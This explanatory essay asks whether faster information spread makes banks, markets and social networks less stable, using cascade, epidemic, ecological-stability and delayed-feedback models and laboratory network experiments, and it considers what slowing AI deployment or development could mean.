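# Does faster information make social systems less stable, and should AI be deployed more slowly?

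## What speed, shock size and instability mean

Banks, stock markets and online networks all depend on information passing from one participant to the next. Economists, sociologists and physicists have studied whether such systems become less stable when information travels faster. The claim is that a rumour, a price fall or a change of habit does more damage because it spreads quickly, even when the event that set it off is no larger. If this is true, there may be a case for deliberately slowing some things down. Artificial intelligence is an obvious candidate, since AI systems can read, write and trade much faster than people.

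The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology start-ups, shows why it is hard to check whether faster information makes social systems less stable. Depositors withdrew 25% of the bank's deposits on 9 March 2023 and were due to withdraw another 62% the next day, when regulators closed it. Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, lost 30% of its funding over ten days in 1984. Smartphones and online banking may explain some of the difference, but the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) estimates that technology since the 1970s saved smaller depositors only a few hours, or a day or two at most. Insurance covered only 6% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, and many of its customers shared the same venture capital backers, who reportedly advised them to withdraw. These factors are hard to separate from the effect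 of speed because nobody can observe how the same customers would have acted if transfers had been slower.

### Terms

*Shock size* is the magnitude of the original disturbance before it spreads. For a false rumour that a bank is short of cash, it is how many people hear the rumour at the start and how alarming it is. *Propagation speed* is how quickly a signal, belief or behaviour passes from one person, firm or machine to the next. *Reach* is the share of the system that the change finally affects. *Response time* is how long correctors need to notice a problem and act. Correctors may be regulators, fact-checkers, engineers, or traders who buy when a price has fallen too far.

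A *cascade* is a chain in which each actor's change prompts further actors to change. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) models this with one rule, under which each person watches some neighbours and switches once a set fraction of them has switched. This is called *threshold contagion*. A cold spreads differently, because a single contact can pass it on no matter how many healthy contacts a person has. Watts reserved the term *global cascade* for one that reaches more than a fixed share of a large network. He simulated random networks of 10,000 members, switched one member in each, and found that this could set off a global cascade within a certain range of network densities. Such cascades were rare, and the shocks that caused them could be indistinguishable beforehand from the shocks that died out.

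So the size of a shock can be a poor guide to its consequences, even when the shock is large. Tessone, Garas and colleagues (2012), in *How big is too big?*, modelled a network in which members that fail pass their load to their neighbours. Changing the size of an already large outside shock by 10 to 50 per cent only slightly altered the risk of system-wide collapse.

*Instability* is a greater chance that a given shock produces a large, self-amplifying or slowly reversed change. A fast reaction alone is not instability. If a company loses a lawsuit and its shares fall within a second to what they are now worth, the price has simply adjusted quickly to new information. Sometimes a fast mass reaction is desirable, as in an evacuation. In *Collective Decision Dynamics in the Presence of External Drivers*, Bassett, Alderson and Carlson (2012) simulated residents deciding whether to flee a hurricane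 or wildfire. Messages among the residents could help or hinder evacuation, depending on how much influence the official broadcast had relative to the social network. They note that news of a 2011 earthquake in Virginia reached New York on Twitter before the seismic waves did, but that the effect of such speed on collective behaviour is less clear.

### How researchers measure instability

Different measures of instability can give conflicting results. Watts tracked the probability that a small push starts a global cascade and, separately, the expected size of a cascade that does start. In his densely connected networks, cascades were either tiny or enormous, with few in between, so a long period without a large one was weak evidence of safety. Bassett and colleagues recorded the share of people who had acted over time and how long it took for half to act. The final share measures reach.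 The time to the halfway point measures only speed, so a short time could mean a panic or a well-run evacuation.

*Systemic risk measured by systems resiliency to initial shocks* (2023) instead fixes the outcome and measures the largest loss a financial network can absorb when the loss is uniform across institutions. A smaller maximum means a more fragile system.

The usual measure of instability in markets is *price volatility*, the typical size of price changes over a set interval, often their standard deviation. If news that once moved a price by 2% over an hour now does so in a minute, volatility measured by the minute rises, but volatility measured by the day stays the same. *Time to recover* is how long prices, deposits or services take to return to near their earlier level after a shock. A price that halves and recovers within twenty minutes has high volatility but a short recovery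 time, and which matters more depends on who had to sell before the price recovered.

### Four changes that people call "faster"

If everything sped up twofold, events would happen in the same order and end the same way. People would hear a rumour about a bank in half the time, but the bank would also deny it, and customers would read the denial, in half the time. Watts's condition for global cascades depends on how many connections people have and how easily each of them switches, and doesn't include time. A uniform speed-up is rare in practice, though, because people still sleep and courts still take weeks.

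A rumour reaches more people before it is corrected if spreading speeds up and correction does not. Suppose a rumour about a bank starts with one person, its audience doubles at every step, and the bank needs six hours to publish a denial. If each step takes an hour, 64 people have heard the rumour by then. If each step takes half an hour, there are twelve steps instead of six, and 4,096 people have heard it. The number of steps that fit into the response time is therefore the quantity to watch.

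*Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* (Dushoff and Park, 2021) derives the exact conditions for stopping an infectious disease. It describes an epidemic by its strength *R*, the number of new infections that a typical case causes, and its speed *r*, the exponential rate at which cases grow. Some interventions, such as vaccinating a fixed share of people, cut transmission by the same factor throughout an infection. They stop the disease if that factor is at least *R*, however fast the disease spreads. Other interventions, such as finding and isolating carriers, work at a rate of φ per day, so a carrier has a probability of exp(−φτ) of escaping them for τ days. These succeed only if φ is at least *r*.

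In one of Dushoff and Park's examples, based on COVID-19, cases double every three days, which gives an *r* of about 0.231 per day. An isolation programme with φ = 0.3 would end that epidemic. If every interval between one infection and the next were halved, *R* would stay the same but *r* would double to about 0.46, and the same programme would fail. Vaccination would work as well as before. A fact-checker who needs some hours per story resembles the isolation programme, while a rule that blocks a fixed share of forwarded messages resembles the vaccine. Whether extra speed does harm therefore depends partly on the kind of correction a society relies on.

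Alternatively, only some participants may become faster. *Latency* is the delay between an event or order and the system's reaction to it, and a *speed differential* is the advantage some participants have over others in receiving or acting on information. Slower participants risk *adverse selection*, a trader's loss from dealing with someone who has newer or better information, and may respond by trading less or leaving the market. Average speed and the speed differential can change in different directions. According to the St. Louis Fed, major corporations could withdraw money electronically by the late 1970s, and online banking had reached households and small businesses by 2008. Online banking made the average depositor faster while narrowing the gap between large and small depositors.

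People also say "faster" when more people are connected or when they act at the same time. The Black Death spread through medieval Europe at about 1.5 km a day, while infections such as Zika can now spread at hundreds of kilometres a day. APS Physics' *Predicting Contagion Speed* attributes the difference to how connected a society is. A bank run can be faster because customers withdraw at the same time, even if none of them moves money more quickly than before. A bank that can raise cash worth 5% of its deposits each day can pay out a quarter of them over a working week but not in an afternoon.

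Contagion can be harder to start in networks where it spreads faster. *Speed vs Resilience in Contagion* (Koh and Morris, 2022) models people along a line, each with more ties to those nearby than to those far off, who switch once a large enough share of their neighbours have. Near ties determine whether contagion can start, because the first adopters have to make up a large enough share of somebody's neighbours. Far ties determine how fast it eventually travels. Shifting ties from near to far therefore makes contagion harder to start but faster once it has started. If the ties follow a bell curve, doubling its width doubles both the number of first adopters needed and the final speed. Anyone who assumed that the fastest of these networks were the most fragile would rank them in reverse order. However, a network with fewer ties of middling length, and more of both the near and the far kind,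 can be both easier to set off and faster, provided that people need only a small share of their neighbours to switch before they do.

### How to tell whether speed matters by itself

The clean test is to repeat the same shock in the same network, with the same people and response time, at different propagation speeds, and compare how often a large or lasting change follows. Let *P*(*s*, *N*, *T*, *v*) be the probability of such a change after a shock of size *s* in a network *N*, where correctors need time *T* and the signal moves at speed *v*. Speed has an independent effect if *P* changes with *v* while *s*, *N* and *T* stay constant. Holding all three constant is very hard outside a computer simulation.

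In a model, researchers can easily change one factor at a time because they write the rules. *Distress propagation in complex networks* (2015) shows the care this takes, though it varies shocks rather than speed. Its simulations apply losses to different fractions of a set of banks and adjust the loss per bank so that the total covers the same range in every case. A 0.5% loss at every bank then counts the same as a 5% loss at a tenth of them. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, use language models as depositors and represent the communication among them explicitly, so one could speed up the messages without changing the bank's finances. But any model's results follow from its rules, so if real depositors behave differently, the answer may be wrong even when only one factor has changed.

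A laboratory experiment replaces the rules with real people. The experimenter randomly assigns volunteers to a fast or slow version of the same task, so that the groups differ only in speed, apart from chance differences. But a few dozen people playing for small sums over an hour or two may not panic the way depositors with a payroll to meet would.

For larger systems, researchers look for a *natural experiment*, an outside event that changes speed for some people and not for others, for reasons unrelated to how stable they were. For example, a cable might reach one port a year before the next. Researchers often analyse such events with a *difference-in-differences* comparison, which subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected one. If volatility rises from 10 to 16 in the ports with a cable and from 10 to 13 in those without, the estimated effect is 3, assuming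 volatility would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the cable.

Events used to study the effect of speed usually change other things too. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* compares banks by their exposure to Twitter before the run on Silicon Valley Bank. During the run, the highly exposed banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value. This is good evidence that social media mattered. But when a bank is widely discussed on Twitter, news about it reaches more people as well as travelling faster, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the extra loss was due to speed.

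A case report reconstructs one event from records and testimony. It can establish the order in which things happened, often to the minute, and rule out some explanations, but it has no second version of the event for comparison. For example, if the large depositors in the 1984 run already had electronic transfers, the lack of them cannot explain why the run took ten days. Investigators also tend to write up disasters, whereas Watts's simulations suggest that equally large shocks very often have no noticeable effect. A collection of reports that includes fast collapses but leaves out cases where information moved just as fast and nothing collapsed will make speed look more dangerous than it is.

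### What "slowing AI" can mean

The policy question is similarly loose, because "slowing AI" can mean at least three different measures. One is to delay individual actions. For example, a trading program's order might take effect half a second after the program sends it, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) might have to wait an hour before a large payment goes through. Such delays directly reduce propagation speed.

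A *staged rollout* releases a finished system to successively larger groups, with a chance to stop between stages. It limits the system's reach, so fewer people are exposed when a fault is discovered, but it does not slow the system's individual actions. It works only for faults that show up in small groups, so a fault that appears only when millions of copies interact will go unnoticed in the early stages.

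Staged rollout affects *deployment pace*, how fast existing systems come into use. *Development pace* is how fast companies build more capable ones. Slowing deployment doesn't necessarily slow development, because a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies addressed development pace in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei (2026), who co-founded and runs Anthropic, one of those companies, also called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for models' capabilities to improve more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up.

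Evidence from banks and stock exchanges is most directly relevant to delays before individual actions, because there too a signal passes from one actor to another and someone can delay it. It is less directly relevant to the pace of development. Slower development would give engineers and regulators more months to find and fix a weakness before the next generation of systems arrives. It would not change the response time, which is the time they need to do this, or slow any particular rumour or price.

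## What mathematical models predict

In most mathematical models, whether faster spreading makes the outcome worse depends on what else speeds up at the same time.

### Rumours as epidemics

The standard model of an epidemic can also describe the spread of a rumour. It sorts people into those who have not heard the rumour, those who believe it and pass it on, and those who have lost interest. Suppose each believer tells 0.4 people a day and loses interest after five days on average. The spreading rate is then 0.4 per day and the recovery rate is 0.2 per day. Dividing the first by the second gives *R*₀, the total number of people one believer tells, which here is 2. Dushoff and Park call this number strength.

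The final reach depends on *R*₀ alone. If everyone who ever believes the rumour tells *R*₀ others at random, the average member of the population hears it *R*₀ × reach times. By chance, a share exp(−*R*₀ × reach) of people never hear it at all. Everyone else comes to believe it, so

reach = 1 − exp(−*R*₀ × reach)

For an *R*₀ of 2, the solution is about 80%.

If both rates double, each believer tells 0.8 people a day but loses interest after two and a half days. *R*₀ is still 2, so the rumour again reaches 80% of people, but it runs its course in half the time. If only the spreading rate doubles, *R*₀ rises to 4 and the rumour reaches about 98%.

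The effect of such a doubling depends on the initial *R*₀. A rumour with an *R*₀ of 0.9 dies out after reaching about ten people on average, but at 1.8 it can reach 73% of the population. Going from 4 to 8 adds only about two percentage points to the share reached. Faster spreading therefore most increases the reach of rumours that would otherwise have narrowly failed to catch on.

### A correction with a fixed date

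Many corrections, such as the publication of an audit, arrive on a date that doesn't depend on how far the rumour has spread. If 100 people believe a rumour and the number doubles every two days, there are 3,200 believers on day 10. If it doubles every day, there are 102,400. To hold the faster rumour to 3,200 believers, the correction would have to come on day 5. A one-day delay also matters more for the faster rumour, because it doubles the number of believers instead of raising it by 41%.

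The final reach now depends on speed as well as *R*₀, because the correction interrupts the rumour before it has finished spreading. If the correction comes late enough, speed stops mattering again. In a town of 50,000, even the slower rumour would reach most people in about three weeks, so a correction on day 30 would be too late to limit either rumour.

### Stability in large networks

Ecologists have studied what happens when something slightly disturbs every part of a system at once. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, worked out when a large food web would settle down again. He assumed *S* species, each of which would return to its normal population at a rate *d* if it lived alone. Any two of them interact with probability *C*, and the strengths of the interactions are random, with a standard deviation of σ. As Jacquet (2016) explains, May predicted that the web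 could be stable only if

σ√(*SC*) < *d*

With 100 species, a 10% chance that any two interact, a σ of 0.2 and a *d* of 1, the left side is 0.63, so the web is stable. If the chance of interacting rises to 30%, the left side becomes 1.10 and small disturbances grow. If the chance stays at 10% but the interactions become twice as strong (a σ of 0.4), the left side is 1.26 and the web is also unstable.

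Both σ and *d* are rates. If everything in the food web happened ten times as fast, σ would be 2 and *d* would be 10, and the web would still be stable because 6.3 is less than 10. Speeding up every rate equally also leaves the stability of any other linear system unchanged. In a linear system, the rates of change are proportional to the disturbances, so d*x*/d*t* = *Ax*, where *x* lists the disturbances and the matrix *A* holds all the rates. Any disturbance is a mixture of patterns, and each pattern grows or shrinks at a rate given by the real part of one of the *eigenvalues* of *A*. The system is stable if all of these real parts are negative. Multiplying every rate by ten multiplies every eigenvalue by ten, which leaves the signs of the real parts the same. Disturbances therefore shrink ten times as fast in a stable system and grow ten times as fast in an unstable one.

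A system can become unstable when its interactions speed up but its damping does not. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, write May's condition for stability as √(*SC*) < *d*/σ, where *SC* is roughly the average number of links per species, *d* is the rate of damping, and σ is the spread of interaction strengths. Adding links can therefore make a system unstable even if *d* and σ stay the same.

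*Are large complex economic systems unstable?* (Sinha, 2010) applies the condition to an imaginary market of *N* traders. Left alone, each trader always drifts back to an even chance of buying or selling, but each also reacts to some of the others. Once *NC*σ² exceeds 1, a small imbalance between buyers and sellers grows.

May's condition implies that ecosystems with many interacting species, such as rainforests and coral reefs, should tend to be unstable, yet they persist. Real food webs are not random, and Allesina and Tang found that their stability depends on the type of interaction. Pairs in which one species gains and the other loses, such as predator and prey, make a web more stable, while pairs that help each other or compete make it less stable. Depositors who copy one another are more like species that help each other, because each one's move reinforces the other's, so May's condition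 may overestimate the stability of crowds.

### How losses pass between banks

*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) extended the comparison to finance. In its simplest model, all banks are the same size and have the same number of lenders. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, of which 20 are loans to other banks, and capital of 3 to absorb losses. If a shock destroys a tenth of its other assets, the bank loses 8 and fails, and its lenders bear the remaining 5. A single lender with capital of 3 would also fail, but four such lenders would lose 1.25 each and survive.

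More links can also protect a system, because they dilute each loss. But if banks have so little capital that failures continue into later rounds, more links spread those failures to more banks. Haldane and May thought that falling asset prices were almost certainly a more important way for shocks to spread. A failing bank sells its assets, which lowers their value at every other bank that holds them, so the shock grows as more banks fail. When banks call in their loans to each other for fear of running short of cash, that shock also does not weaken as it spreads.

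Banks that hold similar assets can fail together even if they have no links to each other. Haldane and May imagine *N* banks and *N* unrelated types of asset, each with a small probability *e* of collapsing. If every bank holds a different asset, all of them fail together with probability *e*^*N*. If every bank spreads its money evenly over all the assets, each bank is much safer, but the chance that all fail together rises to *N*^*N* × *e*^*N* / *N*!, by their formula. With five banks, that is about 26 times as high as when each holds a different asset.

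The model doesn't specify how long each round of failures lasts, so the same banks fail whether a round takes a month or a minute. A faster sequence is worse only if it prevents someone from intervening between rounds, for instance a central bank lending to the surviving banks.

*Pathways towards instability in financial networks* (Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues, 2016) examines the point at which a network of banks begins to amplify losses. It divides the amount each bank has lent to another by the lender's equity, which is its assets minus its debts. Suppose three banks form a circle, each has lent 1.2 times its own equity to the next, and lenders write down a loan by the same percentage of equity that the borrower has lost. If one bank loses 10% of its equity, its lender loses 12%, the next loses 14.4%, and the loss returns to the first bank as 17.3%. If the loans were 0.8 times equity,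 it would return as 5.1%.

In a larger network many such circles overlap, and the network is unstable if the largest eigenvalue of the table of loans is above 1. Limits on single loans do not guarantee stability. If eight banks each lend just under 15% of their equity to each of the other seven, the eigenvalue can still be above 1, since seven times 15% is 105%. Bardoscia and colleagues also used the 2013 balance sheets of 50 large European banks, though they had to guess who had lent to whom. They started with a network without circles and added loans one at a time, while holding each bank's total lending and borrowing constant. Some of the networks became unstable when only 3% of the possible loans existed, even though nothing had sped up.

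### People who wait for others

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) calls a contagion *simple* if one source is enough to pass it on and *complex* if it takes two or more. Threshold contagion is complex whenever the threshold is more than one contact. Strikes usually spread this way, since few people join because one acquaintance has. A complex contagion needs different sources, so repeated exposure to the same one does not help. If each meeting with a sick colleague carries a 10% risk of infection, ten meetings carry a risk of 65%. But if a person will join a strike only after two friends have, ten appeals from one friend are not enough.

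Centola and Macy give several reasons why people might wait. Joining a protest is less risky when others have joined, a strange story is more credible from several people than from one, an odd fashion looks less odd once friends wear it, and excitement builds in a crowd.

Long-distance ties affect simple and complex contagions differently. Centola and Macy modelled a ring of people who know only their near neighbours, then rewired some of the ties at random to people far away. A few such ties greatly speed up the spread of a disease or a piece of news. But a complex contagion needs more than one source, so a single long tie cannot start one at the far end, and rewiring that tie also removes it from its original neighbourhood. The higher the thresholds, the more random ties it took to speed up a complex contagion and the fewer it took to prevent it altogether. Centola later tested the idea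 on volunteers.

The result depends on people keeping strictly to their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) models people who have a small chance of adopting a behaviour before enough of their contacts have. Even this small chance makes long ties speed up the contagion. The paper concludes that anyone trying to spread a behaviour should encourage long ties rather than ties between friends of friends. So the disagreement is partly an empirical one about how often people act on a single source.

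Koh and Morris give exact formulas for the trade-off between starting a contagion and speeding it up. In their line of people, half of each person's ties go to the left and half to the right. Suppose the ties follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the share of contacts needed for a switch, *q*, is 0.3. The first adopters are a block of neighbours. Somebody standing at the edge of the block will join if at least 30% of their ties fall inside it, which requires the block to be longer than

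σ × Φ⁻¹(*q* + ½) = 0.84σ

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve into a distance from its centre.

Once the block has grown very long, a person some way ahead of it will join if 30% of their ties reach back as far as its edge. That is true up to a distance of 0.52σ. The block therefore grows by 0.52σ on each side in every round, and the final speed is

2σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − *q*) = 1.05σ

If *q* is one half or more, contagion cannot start from any finite block, because a person at the edge has only half their ties on the block's side. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010) attributes a more general version of this limit to work by Morris.

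To illustrate the exception to the trade-off, Koh and Morris compare a bell curve that has a σ of 2 with a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharper peak and much longer tails, and so fewer ties of middling length. Their formulas give these values:

| Share of contacts needed (*q*) | Distribution of ties | Smallest starting block | Final speed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Bell curve | 0.51 | 5.1 |
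| 0.1 | Cauchy | 0.32 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | Bell curve | 1.68 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | Cauchy | 1.38 | 1.5 |

Contagion is easier to start in the Cauchy network both when people need a tenth of their contacts to switch before they do and when they need three tenths, but it spreads faster in the first case and slower in the second. Koh and Morris prove that no network can make contagion both easier to start and faster than another network does at every threshold. A network that is dangerous for easy, low-risk behaviour, such as forwarding a joke, might therefore be fairly safe for behaviour that people hesitate over.

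In these formulas, speed is the distance a contagion travels per round, which depends on the layout of the ties. Technology can also shorten the rounds. If people check on their contacts every minute instead of every day, every contagion in the table travels 1,440 times as fast but still needs the same starting block as before. If a behaviour now spreads faster, we therefore need to know whether the layout of the ties or the length of the rounds changed before we can tell whether it has also become easier to set off.

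A group's behavior also depends on what people can see of each other. Bassett and colleagues compared two cases in their evacuation model: residents either shared their opinions of the danger or saw only whether others had left. When residents saw only decisions, long periods of little activity were followed by sudden cascades, and it became hard to predict when the group would act.

### Corrections based on old information

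So far, faster spreading has been harmless or harmful. In models of delayed correction, faster information can make a system more stable. The simplest of them is

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* × *x*(*t* − τ)

where *x* is the distance from equilibrium, such as the gap between a share's price and its value. Traders push the price back with strength *k*, but they react to the gap as it was a time τ ago. The gap closes only if *k*τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57.

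Suppose a share's price has been 10 cents above its value for some time when traders begin to sell. They keep selling after the price has fallen to that value, because they still see the old gap. The price then falls too low, and whether it eventually settles depends on how far it overshoots. The table gives the successive highs and lows, calculated directly from the equation.

| Strength *k* (per hour) | Delay τ (hours) | *k*τ | Gap in cents at each extreme | Result |
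|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | +10, −5, +2.4 | Settles |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | +10, −15, +21 | Swings grow |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +10, −5, +2.4 | Settles twice as fast as in the top row |

Doubling the strength of the reaction to two-hour-old prices makes the market unstable, and halving the delay then makes it stable again. The top and bottom rows have the same swings because one row is a sped-up copy of the other.

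At the limit of π/2, the delay is a quarter of a full price cycle. The traders then push hardest when the price is exactly right, so the swings neither grow nor shrink. Players in laboratory supply-chain games overshoot similarly when their orders take time to arrive.

*Network Synchronization in a Noisy Environment with Time Delays* (Hunt, Korniss and Szymanski, 2010) extended this to networks whose members keep adjusting to their neighbours, such as computers that share out work among themselves. Random disturbances constantly affect every member. The network is stable only if τλ < π/2, where τ is the delay and λ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix describing the links. If all links have a strength of 1, λ is at least slightly more than the number of links of the best-connected member, and at most twice that number. With a delay of 0.1, such a network is certain to be stable if no member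 has more than seven links, and certain to be unstable if any member has sixteen. A well-connected member reacts to all its neighbours at once, so its total reaction to old information is strong even when each link is weak.

Without a delay, a stronger reaction always keeps the members closer together, but Hunt and colleagues found that with a delay the fluctuations are smallest when *k*τ is about 0.73, a little under half the limit. Even then, their variance is proportional to the delay, so halving the delay would halve the variance, provided the members also adjusted the strength of their reactions. Hunt and colleagues relied on numerical fitting, and Hod (2010) later derived the best achievable result algebraically in *Analytic treatment of the network synchronization problem with time delays*.

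In a simulated network of 100 members with a delay 20% above the limit, the differences between members grew exponentially. The network became stable when each link carried out its adjustments only some of the time. By the model's formula, cutting the strength of the reactions by a little more than a sixth is enough to make this network stable. Above the limit, members drifted apart much more slowly with no adjustments at all than with all of them.

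Slowing a system down can therefore make it more or less stable, depending on what is slowed. A rule that makes traders react less strongly lowers *k* and makes the market more stable, but a rule that delays their information or their orders raises τ and can make it less stable. Some rules do both. If traders may act only once a minute, they react less often, but on average they also act on slightly older prices.

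Sinha pointed out that faster communication should calm markets if delay causes the swings, but thought markets had instead become more volatile as trading sped up. Sinha suggested that this happens because information passes through intermediaries and between separate groups of traders, which creates several delays of different lengths. When trading speeds up, new disturbances may hit a group before it has settled from the last one. Sinha did not put this explanation into equations or measure whether volatility had risen.

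### Fast opinion and slow government

The physicist Claudius Gros applied delayed feedback to democracy. Gros (2017), in *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics*, uses two quantities, the state of democratic institutions *D* and the values of the electorate *V*, both scaled so that they equal 1 in equilibrium. They follow two equations:

*a* × d*D*/d*t* = *V*(*t* − *T*) − *D*(*t*)

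*b* × d*V*/d*t* = *F*(*D*(*t*)) − *V*(*t*)

In the model, institutions take *a* = 4 years to adapt, and they adapt to what voters wanted *T* = 4 years ago, because voters have to wait for elections and laws take time. Basic political values change over *b* = 15 years. People want less additional democracy as they get more of it, which the model describes with the function *F*(*D*) = 2/(1 + exp(β(*D* − 1))). A larger β means that voters react more sharply to a small departure from equilibrium.

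With a β of 5, the system settles over about two decades. Above a β of about 11.4, it never settles. At a β of 20, for example, institutions and values keep shifting in response to each other, in a cycle of about 24.5 years. Recovery from a shock slows well before β reaches that limit, and already takes about three decades at a β of 7.5, because quicker opinions prolong the overshooting near the limit. Without any delay, the system is stable however sharply voters react.

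Gros converts β into a reaction time of 2*b*/β, which is 30 years divided by β, and estimates that instability sets in when opinion reacts within 7 to 15 months. This range comes from a version of the model in which politicians respond to a mixture of past demands, with recent ones counting most. An average delay of four years gives a limit of 15 months, and an average delay of one year gives 7. If the delay is always exactly four years, however, the critical β of 11.4 corresponds to about 32 months, more than double the limit for mixed delays with the same average. Nobody has measured how these delays are actually distributed. With mixed delays, the instability disappears if institutions adapt immediately to the demands that reach them.

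In this model, opinion speeds up because voters react more strongly to the same event, which is like raising *k* in the price example. Hearing about events sooner would be more like lowering τ, which could help stability. As evidence, Gros points to Australian polls on political values with a cycle of about 20 years. These cycles had been observed only since the early 1990s, so by 2017 there had been little more than one. Gros says that a proper test would need far more data.

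A follow-up, *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019), reports that the charts have sped up and suggests that political opinion may have too. Even if opinion does change faster, the quicker turnover of hit songs is weak evidence of how sharply voters react to their governments.

### Ratios, and what the models leave out

Stability in these models depends on ratios of rates, or on products of a rate and a delay, because whether a system is stable cannot depend on the units used to measure time. The numerical value of a single rate does depend on those units, since 0.5 per hour is the same as 12 per day. Only combinations in which the units cancel, such as *R*₀, σ/*d* or *k*τ, can separate stable systems from unstable ones. For a rumour that awaits a correction, the combination is the response time divided by the doubling time. A signal is therefore too fast only relative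 to how quickly people can respond, and a society can restore the balance by speeding up their response or by slowing the signal down.

May's condition and the delay equations apply to small disturbances near an equilibrium. A bank run is a large disturbance, and there may be no equilibrium to return to once the bank has closed. Most of the models also have a fixed network, but frightened people look for new sources and cut off old ones. In the delay equations, the correction always pushes in the right direction, but a hurried regulator or fact-checker may be wrong.

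The physicist Neil Johnson objected to Haldane and May's paper on similar grounds. According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, Johnson wanted "rigorous statistical validation" before anyone based policy on such models, and compared them to a paper plane enlarged to the size of an airliner. The economist Thomas Lux responded to the paper more favourably and thought it essential to use what researchers already knew about networks. Both positions are reasonable, since the models can show that a claim such as "faster is always worse" is wrong, but they cannot be used to measure how far a real banking system is from its limit.

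The models leave out the possibility that people may behave differently when information arrives faster, which is their most serious omission on the question of speed. A researcher can halve τ in the equations and leave *k* unchanged, but in a real market, traders who get fresher prices may also trade on them more aggressively. If the delay τ falls from two hours to one while the strength of the reaction *k* rises from 0.5 to 2, then *k*τ rises from 1 to 2, and a stable market becomes unstable even though everyone in it is better informed.

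## Laboratory experiments on groups, networks and delays

Researchers have varied the layout of networks and the length of delays in laboratory experiments. Slower sharing sometimes helped groups solve hard problems, but shorter delays helped players managing a supply chain.

### A health forum in two kinds of network

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were often buddies of each other. Centola rewired the ties in the random networks so that this was rare and members were fewer steps apart. Whenever someone registered for a new health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to join. Nobody outside the study knew of the forum, so advertising could not affect the results.

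Each of the six trials compared a clustered network with a random one that had the same number of members (between 98 and 144) and the same number of buddies per member. Centola started each network with messages from one random member and let it run for three weeks. On average, 54% of members joined the forum in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones. Registrations also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks, at about one an hour compared with one every four hours.

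People were more likely to join after hearing from two buddies than from one, and a third message had a smaller additional effect. Fewer than 15% of the people who joined after one message ever returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

Centola's results support the idea that shortcuts between distant people can hold back a behaviour that needs reinforcement. But the first people to register in each network had received only one message, so not everyone can have strictly needed two. Registering for a website is also easy, and Centola expected harder changes, such as going on a diet, to depend even more on clustering. Emails travelled equally fast in both kinds of network, so the experiment tested the layout of the ties, not the speed of messages.

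### When a group settles too early

If information spreads quickly, a group may commit to a mediocre solution before anyone has found a better one. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated 100 agents working on a problem with many fairly good solutions. Each agent copied its best neighbour's solution if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change to its own. When every agent could see every other, they all soon copied the same decent solution and got stuck, because no small change improved it. Agents with only a few neighbours improved more slowly but ended with better solutions, because different parts of the network kept working on different solutions for longer.

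In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) tested this on people and found the opposite. In 256 online games, groups of 16 searched a hidden landscape for the most valuable spot. Each player could see the choices and scores of three others. Groups did better in networks that spread information quickly, even though this kind of landscape should have favoured slow ones.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed 232 of these games. The average score fell by 4.65 points for each additional step between the average pair of players. The eight networks ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps, which implies a gap of about 8 points between the fastest and the slowest. If each game counts separately, a slope this steep would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But there were only eight networks, and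 comparing their averages raises that figure to about 8%, so the evidence is weaker than the first figure suggests.

Human players also kept exploring. In He and colleagues' reanalysis, only 54% of the players' moves landed close to a neighbour's previous choice. On a map about 100 squares wide, the average distance between players was 43 squares at the start and still 10 at the end.

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) made people behave more like Lazer and Friedman's agents. They asked 180 data scientists to choose the best variables for a statistical model, in eight trials of 15 rounds each. In the fast network, everyone saw the group's top four solutions. In the slow one, each person saw the solutions of four neighbours on a ring. If someone tried a worse model, the software returned them to their previous one.

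The slow network found the better solution in all eight trials, and its best solution was 20% better on average. It found the best possible solution in four trials, which the fast network never did. Members of both networks explored equally often, but those in the slow one started from more varied solutions. But after the first round, the average solution in the fast network was 69% better, so fast sharing would have looked better in a one-round experiment.

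### What in the task decides

How group members copy each other explains part of the disagreement. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) reproduced both results in simulations by changing how agents learn from each other. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?* reports that fast networks do better when members adopt the most common solution around them, and slow networks do better when members copy the best performer. Waiting for a solution to become common preserves variety for longer.

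People can also ask their contacts for advice. In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) simulated agents with different skills who could either copy a neighbour's solution or ask what that neighbour would try next in their place. Slow networks did better when agents mostly copied, and fast networks did better when they mostly asked for advice.

The effect of sharing information also depends on the problem. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), volunteers guessed numbers and saw their neighbours' scores. In an earlier version of the experiment, groups found the answer fastest with full sharing when the scores had only one peak. When there were several peaks, a network of mostly local ties with a few shortcuts was faster. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) found that dense clustering in 16-person networks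 had different effects within one task, leading people to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories.

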